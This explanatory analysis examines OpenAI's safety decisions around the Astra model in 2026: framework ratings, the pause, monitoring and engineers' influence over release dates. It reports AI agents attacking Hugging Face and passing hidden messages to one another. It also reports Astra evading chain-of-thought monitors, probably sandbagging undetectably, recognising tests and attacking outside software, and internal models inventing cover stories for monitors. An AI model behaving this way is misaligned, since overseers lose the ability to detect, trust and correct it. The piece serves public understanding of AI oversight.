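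The security firm Irregular got less dramatic results. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target.

OpenAI's leaders could have used this evidence to argue for a lower rating, because the definition requires success against "many" well-protected systems and the company described successes against one browser and one operating system. They took the cautious view, as Anthropic's leaders had with Claude Opus 4. But by the time they settled on the Critical rating, they also considered the safeguards sufficient, so the rating caused no further delay.

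### What OpenAI had to build

Much of the work went into securing OpenAI's own research. A model that can break into well-protected systems might also break out of its training or testing environment, so engineers built stronger sandboxes, sealed environments for running untrusted code. They also limited network connections so that a break-in at one point would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. They removed shared services that an attacker might exploit, reduced permanent access rights, and encrypted saved versions of Astra.

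Researchers could not resume a paused job until it met the new rules, and some jobs needed further changes first. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first, so people studying whether Astra was safe could restart sooner than many of their colleagues.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything worrying to slower automated investigators, which check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of theft, destructive behaviour or tampering with safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are supposed to pause the activity if they can't. A dangerous run might therefore continue for about an hour after the system first flags it.

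OpenAI had previously monitored only the research it considered most dangerous. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. On 7 August, OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra with tools.

New versions of Astra also had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's employees could use them widely as coding assistants. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview was a similar check before internal deployment.

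For the public launch, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests and to apply stricter limits to accounts that looked risky. The company kept the classifiers from GPT-5.6 and added a version of its internal monitoring that can pause or end a customer's task if the model seems to exceed its instructions.

Ordinary customers cannot use much of Astra's hacking ability. With the standard safeguards, the model completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack, which security professionals use to confirm that a security flaw is real. For vetted customers in the Daybreak Blue programme, it completed 92%. OpenAI could launch the model for most people before the company was ready to offer the most dangerous features widely, as was also the case with the release of Claude Fable 5.

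### What the protections cost

OpenAI said that moving its research to safer environments involved "substantial engineering work" and "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not give a dollar figure. Experts estimated that the computing used just to investigate the July hack cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

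Monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI put its overhead at roughly 20% of the computing that it monitors, though the figure varies widely between jobs. This does not make every training run 20% more expensive, because only part of a run consists of the model attempting tasks. Suppose that this part takes up 60% of the computing and OpenAI monitors all of it. Monitoring then adds

0.20 × 60% = 12%

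to the total. On the same number of chips, a run that would have lasted 50 days takes 56. OpenAI pays this cost on every run, whereas it paid for the two-week pause once.

OpenAI warned that its safeguards might also interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security, and expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Hugging Face had a similar problem when it responded to the July attack. Anthropic's models refused to help, so Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model. The limits on Astra may also have reduced OpenAI's sales, since Forlini reports that the company considers defensive security a critical source of revenue.

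### What the tests found before release

Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so jailbreaks succeeded about a fifth as often (8.5% versus 41%). The test covered only the model. Customers' requests also have to get past the classifiers, so jailbreaks should succeed less often in practice.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI had automated attackers write the prompts to defeat its earlier models, so those models were likely to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise attacks it had seen before.

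OpenAI also had four private firms attack the complete system. None found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's automated search found new ones, and engineers acted to block them. The system card includes no jailbreak test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had done best against the previous model, GPT-5.6, breaking its safeguards against hacking in every round.

Other tests examined whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks and found 34 serious problems with Astra and 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK institute put Astra in very difficult simulated security exercises where the internet appeared to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 trials. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in two of 500. The institute was unsure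 what this implied about real situations, because Astra often suspected it was in a simulation.

The delay gave OpenAI's engineers weeks to build protections, but some outside testers had to work almost as quickly as testers reportedly had with o3 in 2025. Apollo Research had three days to look for deception and sabotage. It found little, but in about half of the trials at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way, partly because it had so little time. The UK institute also had limited time and could not finish some of its tests.

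### The risks OpenAI accepted

The monitoring that OpenAI had just expanded works less well on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It depends partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts. Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. When testers told Astra to conceal sabotage, it sometimes escaped OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI also concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra deliberately doing badly on a test. Undetected failures of this kind would be a serious problem for a framework that relies on tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

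OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, lists the decline as one of its seven main points. The company also had some reassuring results. Monitors that could see Astra's actions were much better at detecting sabotage, and the model still seemed unable to conceal the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

OpenAI justified the release mainly by arguing that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions. If a model behaves well, it matters less that a monitor might miss bad behaviour. But this argument relies heavily on the alignment tests, which Astra may have recognised as tests. On 9 September, OpenAI updated the system card to stress that a lack of observed failures does not prove that the model is reliable in other settings.

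The framework sets no minimum for how well staff must be able to monitor a model, so the decline could not block the launch. OpenAI has promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. A published limit could become a condition for releasing future models, but the company has not said what the limit is.

### A halt in the framework and a partial pause in practice

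For a model with Critical hacking ability, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards strict enough for that level. OpenAI's pause on 7 August was narrower, covering only the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls. Some training and testing continued, as did other research and product work.

OpenAI can argue that this complied with the framework. Between 7 August and 1 September it had found only that it could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic's old policy required treating such a model as if it had crossed the threshold, but OpenAI's framework has no equally clear rule. It does require additional safeguards for a model that OpenAI expects to become Critical, and OpenAI was adding them.

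The word "specified" also makes the halt easier to end than it sounds. Read literally, it requires OpenAI only to write down an adequate standard, which might take days, not to finish building what the standard calls for, which might take months. A separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient.

OpenAI had a good reason not to stop everything, because staff needed to run Astra to find out how dangerous it was and whether the safeguards worked. The company said it was using smaller runs for this purpose. Still, on 18 August it said it had "defined and started implementing" its new security requirements. It had evidently been developing a possibly Critical model while still deciding what protection such a model needed, which the framework seems intended to prevent.

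OpenAI had also expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August, it said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching Critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Astra launched before the new version was public, and its system card still used the thresholds from April 2025. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it met new legal requirements, but said then that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

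OpenAI published the standards for Astra in blog posts and the system card after it had begun to apply them. Its full Safeguards Report is private. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had warned that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally did not state how certain the company had to be that its safeguards worked. Astra was the hardest test of that weakness so far, and the public still cannot tell what result would have led OpenAI to judge the safeguards insufficient.

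The new version could be stricter. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and that it wants to involve outside organisations as its approach develops.

### Whether OpenAI acted too late

OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face a week after it happened. Its AI agents had been leaving one another messages for months without the staff knowing. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that keeping track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, said OpenAI's researchers were worried because the problem seemed more widespread and long-standing than they had first thought.

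The framework makes this criticism harder to answer. Since April 2025 it had required security controls for models rated High, and the listed controls included isolating research jobs and dividing up networks. OpenAI had treated models as High in hacking since February 2026. It must have had some isolation in July, but not enough. In response to the incident, OpenAI made its protections much stronger within weeks, which the written requirement had not led it to do in five months.

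OpenAI replied that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the attack. It had switched them off for testing. This is only a partial defence, because testers often have to switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, and good isolation matters most when they do.

Others thought the response was too small. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that "it will take more than a unilateral temporary pause" for humans to stay in charge. He wants governments to stop companies from building superhuman, autonomous systems altogether. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also saw a need for action beyond one company and called for tools that would let companies and countries coordinate the pace of development.

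### Separating the policy from the incident

The two-week pause was mainly a response to the attack. OpenAI dates it to the weeks after the attack and does not link its start to the finding about Astra. A few days before OpenAI announced that finding, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, said publicly that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The spokesperson likewise said on 1 September that everything had stopped after the attack, and that OpenAI had then taken extra time to make sure the launch was safe.

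The framework more plausibly explains what OpenAI did after 7 August, when it applied its strictest security to Astra, monitored every use of the model with tools, and expanded the tests of its safeguards. OpenAI told reporters that its new protections were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the company had an interest in appearing prepared.

The two causes are hard to separate because the delays could overlap. In an invented example, Astra would have been finished on 10 August without the pause and on 24 August with it, and the protections for a Critical model were ready on 3 September.

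| | Model ready | Critical protections ready | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident and policy | 24 August | 3 September | 3 September |
| Incident only | 24 August | Not required | 24 August |
| Policy only | 10 August | 3 September | 3 September |
| Neither | 10 August | Not required | 10 August |

In this example the total delay is 24 days. Without the policy, the launch would have come ten days earlier. Without the incident, it would have come on the same day, because the protections would still have been unfinished. The incident may have delayed the model, but it also made engineers start on the isolated environments in July. If they had started only on 7 August, the protections might have been ready well after 3 September.

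The largest training run should not count towards the launch delay because it was for future versions of Astra. Holding it back could delay a successor, but it did not delay the release of the September model.

OpenAI also had political reasons to be careful that summer. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes lawmakers stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and in early August the Trump administration was still working out how it would review new models before their release. A visible pause might have helped the company with both lawmakers and the administration. But Anthropic, Google and Meta announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's launch, which gave OpenAI a strong commercial reason not to wait. No published evidence shows whether political or commercial pressure affected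 the release date.

### Karnofsky's prediction

In February 2026, the month Anthropic rewrote its policy, Karnofsky predicted that no frontier AI company would slow down significantly because of a safety policy of this kind. He used the prediction to argue for dropping the commitment to pause. Astra, six months later, is the best candidate for a counterexample.

OpenAI slowed down, and Forlini reports that it had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The delay of a few weeks was significant relative to the time between releases. OpenAI launched Astra 56 days after the public release of GPT-5.6. If the delay was three weeks, the gap would otherwise have been 35 days. The slowdown was still far shorter than the pauses of months or years that Karnofsky feared under Anthropic's old policy.

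It is less clear that OpenAI slowed down because of its policy. The best-documented pause followed a hack that would have pushed almost any company to tighten its security. When the policy did apply, its strictest wording called for a halt, but OpenAI chose a partial pause that it could end as soon as its engineers met the company's new rules. This is roughly what one would expect from Karnofsky's view of such policies.

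Karnofsky's prediction therefore still stands, but narrowly. The finding of 7 August led OpenAI to stop work on a valuable model until protections were in place, and the company gave its framework as the reason, but those protections would take only weeks. His prediction would be wrong if a company held back a finished model for several months under its policy, without a recent security failure. OpenAI could settle much of the question about Astra by publishing the launch date it had planned before the July attack and the one it was working towards on 6 August.

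## Whether building safeguards gives engineers a say over the date

OpenAI's engineers had some control over how long the Astra delay lasted, because paused work could resume only once it met the new security rules. They did not have the final say on whether the protections were necessary or good enough. Executives usually make the final judgement of whether a safeguard is adequate, and they have the most control over the standard it has to meet.

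### What the builders of a safeguard can delay

Suppose that a model and the computing capacity to serve it are ready on 1 June, and that its misuse filter needs 400 days of engineers' work (W). If n engineers start on 1 May and can share the work evenly, the filter is ready on

S = 1 May + W/n + R

where R is the time needed for any repairs that reviewers demand.

| | Engineers | Repairs | Launch |
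|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 8 | None | 20 June |
| Larger team | 10 | None | 10 June |
| Larger team, and reviewers find a hole | 10 | 10 days | 20 June |
| Same hole, but leaders relax the standard | 10 | None | 10 June |

If two more engineers on the safeguards team bring the launch forward by ten days, the team is valuable and may get a bigger budget, but its work only helps the company launch sooner. The power to delay lies with the reviewers who demand repairs, and the company's leaders can take that power away by deciding that a flaw in the safeguards doesn't matter.

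An engineer could also delay a launch by working slowly, but would have to hide it, and a manager who noticed could reassign the work. An engineer who openly asks for more time has to persuade the people who judge the safeguard or set the standard it must meet.

In practice, the roles of building and judging safeguards overlap. Engineers test their own filters before anyone else does, so they can influence how a safeguard is judged without having a vote.

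### Why executives need their engineers

Few chief executives can tell firsthand whether a classifier works. They rely on engineers and testers to tell them, and increasingly have to repeat in public what they hear. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required Risk Reports to describe each covered model's protections and how effective they are. The company also had to report any noteworthy later departure from that description.

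Anthropic also promised to share the complete reports with staff who have regular security clearance, so an engineer can check what executives wrote about the filter. The people who ran the tests would easily spot an exaggerated claim, and such a claim could be illegal in California.

A public goal can help employees who have little authority. According to Karnofsky, anything that endangered one of Anthropic's public safety goals met with "friction and potential escalation". Suppose a product manager wants to switch off a classifier for a large customer. A junior engineer can take the matter to the Responsible Scaling Officer as a threat to a goal the company has announced, rather than having to win an argument with someone more senior.

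Karnofsky expects a missed goal to lead to embarrassment and poor performance reviews. This prospect also gives people a reason to work hard, but mostly towards finishing. A manager who has promised a filter by 1 June has good reason to ask for more staff in April, but also to resent the tester who finds a hole on 31 May. Fear of embarrassment helps the tester only if launching with a weak filter would be more embarrassing than launching late, which depends on how likely outsiders are to discover the weakness.

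Karnofsky thinks safety policies have most of their effect through employees who take them seriously, and he hopes outside pressure will lead less careful companies to hire such people. He does not claim that a policy can make up for a lack of concern about safety. On this view, a policy gives more influence to engineers who already want to use it.

### How leaders can go ahead anyway

In the online discussion of Anthropic's May 2025 security amendment, Greenblatt wrote that he was sceptical of "normal employees having significant influence on high stakes decisions" by pressuring leaders. If a requirement was subjective, such as a good argument that a model is not misaligned, he expected the decision to depend on what Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan considered reasonable.

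Greenblatt expected Anthropic's leaders to do what they thought best even if the company could not meet that standard. He thought they might interpret the policy to allow it, edit the policy in a defensible way, or openly loosen it and point to less careful competitors. He did not expect them to deliberately break clear procedures. Nine months later, Anthropic openly loosened its policy and gave competition as a main reason. Greenblatt was right about the method, though nobody has shown that the company was overruling its engineers.

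Executives can sometimes get their way without changing the rules, by accepting weaker evidence or replacing a reviewer who is hard to convince. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, so it can wait for a term to end. Leaders may not need to apply pressure themselves, since Karnofsky felt it strongly while working under a policy he had helped to invent. Another participant in the 2025 discussion argued that the integrity of Anthropic's staff was "no match for the forces" testing it. He meant the financial incentives of a huge industry and the limits on staff, who could not discuss most of their work with outsiders.

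Greenblatt allowed that empirical evidence could change the minds of Anthropic's leaders, but he expected it to bring their views only partly into line with his before it was too late. The cases from 2025 and 2026 support the idea that evidence is more powerful than pressure. OpenAI slowed work on Astra after several days of hacking tests, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public after the model found thousands of serious software flaws. A working attack on a popular browser is much harder for an executive to dismiss than an engineer's worry, which can be put down to excessive caution.

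Engineers are likely to have more influence over the release date when the concern is hacking than when it is misalignment, because they can demonstrate a break-in but may never catch a model that hides its aims. They also need time and access to the model to find persuasive evidence, and executives control both.

### Resignations

Engineers who can't persuade their leaders can leave. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists four people who had recently left OpenAI by August 2026:

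- Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems
- Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams
- Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist and former head of mission alignment
- Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed for less than a year

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would leave OpenAI if it did not pause. If OpenAI's leaders agreed, staff influenced the schedule without any formal power over it. A company that loses the people who understand its monitoring may need months to replace them, so a two-week pause could be the shorter delay.

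Freedman's view is plausible but hard to test. He was judging OpenAI from outside, and the attack on Hugging Face was reason enough to pause even if nobody had threatened to resign. Axios did not report why the four left, so their departures are weak evidence of a protest about safety or release dates.

An engineer can also resign only once. The threat may influence a launch, but after leaving, the engineer has no access to the model and no part in the next decision, and the remaining colleagues may be less inclined to object. Jan Leike's public resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew attention to his complaint about safety, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4o. He now works at Anthropic, a competitor. The risk of losing staff to rivals should make executives take threats to resign more seriously, at least from people whom rivals want to hire.

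Freedman expected the length and thoroughness of OpenAI's efforts to depend on market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment internally. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. She argued that companies need to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, and that this does not mean a fixed delay.

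### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. A copy of the list from that day, preserved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures, of which 267 (24%) are anonymous. Some of these signers may have worried about their jobs, and others may just have wanted to avoid publicity.

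*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by thezvi, includes the letter's full text. The signatories warned that AI research might soon become largely automated, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown at that time, nor did they ask their employers to delay any model.

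The letter is weak evidence that engineers can pressure executives. Amodei is one of the two people who decide whether Anthropic launches a model, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Employees and executives were together asking the government for help with a problem they said no company could solve alone.

Support varied between companies. Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, compared the number of signatures from each company with its employee count on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These figures probably understate support among researchers, because the employee counts include every kind of job.

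OpenAI paused some of its work that summer, although a larger share of employees had signed at Anthropic. Anthropic said in August that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. OpenAI had just had a serious security failure, which seems to have mattered more than how many employees had signed.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that can't risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, every company would rather all slow down than all race, but each does better by racing whatever the others do. An executive in that position can agree with every engineer who wants more time and still refuse to give it. Karnofsky had rejected this description in February because he thought some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a joint slowdown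 is even harder to arrange, since those companies may not want one.

Some people thought the letter was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, welcomed its admission that society may need to gain time. He objected to its mention of "security measures", which he considers futile against an AI system that can rapidly improve itself. If Soares is right, no engineer could build a safeguard good enough to justify releasing such a system, so engineers could have a useful influence only by stopping the work. thezvi agreed that the wording was soft but defended it as necessary to get so many prominent people to sign.

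### What employees feared in November

Four months later, some employees' doubts had grown much more serious. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their company's most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

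Some of these people thought the problem had a technical solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Researchers and other employees told Axios they feared that executives would put profits before safety, and several thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

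The article shows there was a real debate, but not how many people were on each side. By Trask's count, the two companies had about 16,000 employees in total in July, and some of Mills's sources worked at neither. The article also does not identify a launch that employees delayed.

Engineers may also have fewer clear demonstrations to show a reluctant executive if models become able to deceive them. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected models smarter than humans to "be able to trick us successfully".

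When engineers can't tell whether a model is hiding something, their say over its release date depends on who has the burden of proof. Their uncertainty is a good reason to delay the launch if the company must first show that the model is safe, but the launch can go ahead if the engineers must show that it is dangerous. Anthropic's old policy required the company to show safety, but its current one mostly does not.

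In response to the article, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and that it had already delayed pre-training, the first major stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. Both companies' leaders therefore accept that safeguards can take time, but neither company said in its reply who should decide how much time.

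### Models that a release gate never reaches

If a company kept a model internal, the engineers who build misuse filters would lose most of their influence, because a late filter would have no public launch to delay. The company could still use the model for research, including research on its successors, and sell the results. Some of the people who spoke to Axios suggested offering outside access only through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics.

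Many of the dangers would remain, because a model can escape from a test environment, sabotage the company's research or be stolen before its release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were unreleased.

Safety frameworks cover these risks less strictly than they do public releases. OpenAI's framework mostly restricts deployment rather than development until a model reaches the Critical level.

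Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy relied mostly on disclosure. The company's Risk Reports had to cover its more dangerous internal models, including any that staff were using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic found between reports that it had such a model, it had 30 days to publish a discussion of the risks. Its next Risk Report also had to explain how it had decided to use the model internally and whether that decision still looked reasonable. An engineer could cite these rules in an argument, but the rules did not stop employees from using the model in the meantime.

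OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out protections for each stage of a model's life. The company says it isolates models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when employees use them, and adds protections against misuse and large-scale misalignment before outsiders get access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitoring now covers every internal use in which a model has tools.

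Engineers could have influence at different times, depending on which safeguard they work on. An unfinished sandbox could delay training, a failed alignment test could keep a model from employees, and a late misuse filter could delay a public launch. As more of a model's value comes from internal use, engineers who build sandboxes and monitors will have more bargaining power than those who work on filters.

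### Sign-off and written dissent

Engineers would have more influence if a launch required a written statement from the people who built and tested each safeguard. They could state which version they tested, what standard it met and what doubts they still had. Executives could still overrule them, but only in writing. This would use the embarrassment that Karnofsky describes and make it harder to ignore an inconvenient test result or quietly replace the person who reported it. The safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI do not require such a statement from engineers.

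In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

The guidelines also provide for formal disagreement, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report. The team responsible for the training run has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

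Giving several people a veto can make a big difference. Suppose that three reviewers each have a 40% chance of recognising that a run is too dangerous, and that they judge independently. The chance that at least one of them stops it is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

compared with 40% if one person decides. The real improvement would be smaller, because the reviewers work for the same company, read the same documents and face the same deadlines. The vetoes also belong to senior leaders rather than to the engineers, and they apply to training runs. For a launch, OpenAI's advisory group still makes recommendations and leadership still decides.

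Another rule in the guidelines stops training automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. This may help engineers more, because they normally have to persuade a manager to interrupt a run, whereas under this rule someone has to act to keep it going. Launches could work the same way, with a release date lapsing automatically if a required test is missing.

卜 reports that OpenAI was putting the guidelines into practice and expected to keep changing them. The company also planned to hold senior leaders accountable for their safety cases in performance reviews, which could offset some of the pressure to finish on time. It promised to publish the findings of investigations into serious misalignment incidents but made no such promise about dissent reports. Publishing a summary of each dissent, even months after the training run, would let outsiders see whether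 leaders tend to ignore warnings that turn out to be right.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provided a more limited record of disagreement. After the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a Risk Report, they had to send the internal feedback on it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An engineer's written objection could therefore reach people with power over the chief executive, but normally only after the decision.

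### Protected reporting and outside review

Employees also need to be able to object without losing their jobs. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic promised to let staff report possible violations anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and to update the board on such reports every quarter. Staff can choose who receives a report, and the options include at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise an employer, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. A separate policy published in March added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

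These protections help most when a company breaks its own rules. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide that a weak filter is adequate, they have probably followed the policy, so an engineer who disagrees has no violation to report. California's law also protects warnings about a specific and substantial danger, but an engineer who thinks the filter needs another month may not have evidence of such a danger.

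An outside reviewer can take up that kind of disagreement. Anthropic wants its employees, as well as the public, to take outside reviewers' judgements seriously, so a critical review could strengthen the case of engineers who had already raised the same problem. But independent reviewers are hard to find. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to do the reviews.

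OpenAI is trying a closer form of review. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Transluce and Goodfire would join Apollo Research in independently assessing its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover discussions with employees, the handling of disputes and the publication of results. If managers rejected an engineer's warning, the engineer might be able to explain it to an assessor outside the chain of command. The warning would be most useful if the assessor could make it public before the launch. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments came out at least four weeks after the documents they examined, which would be too late to affect most release dates.
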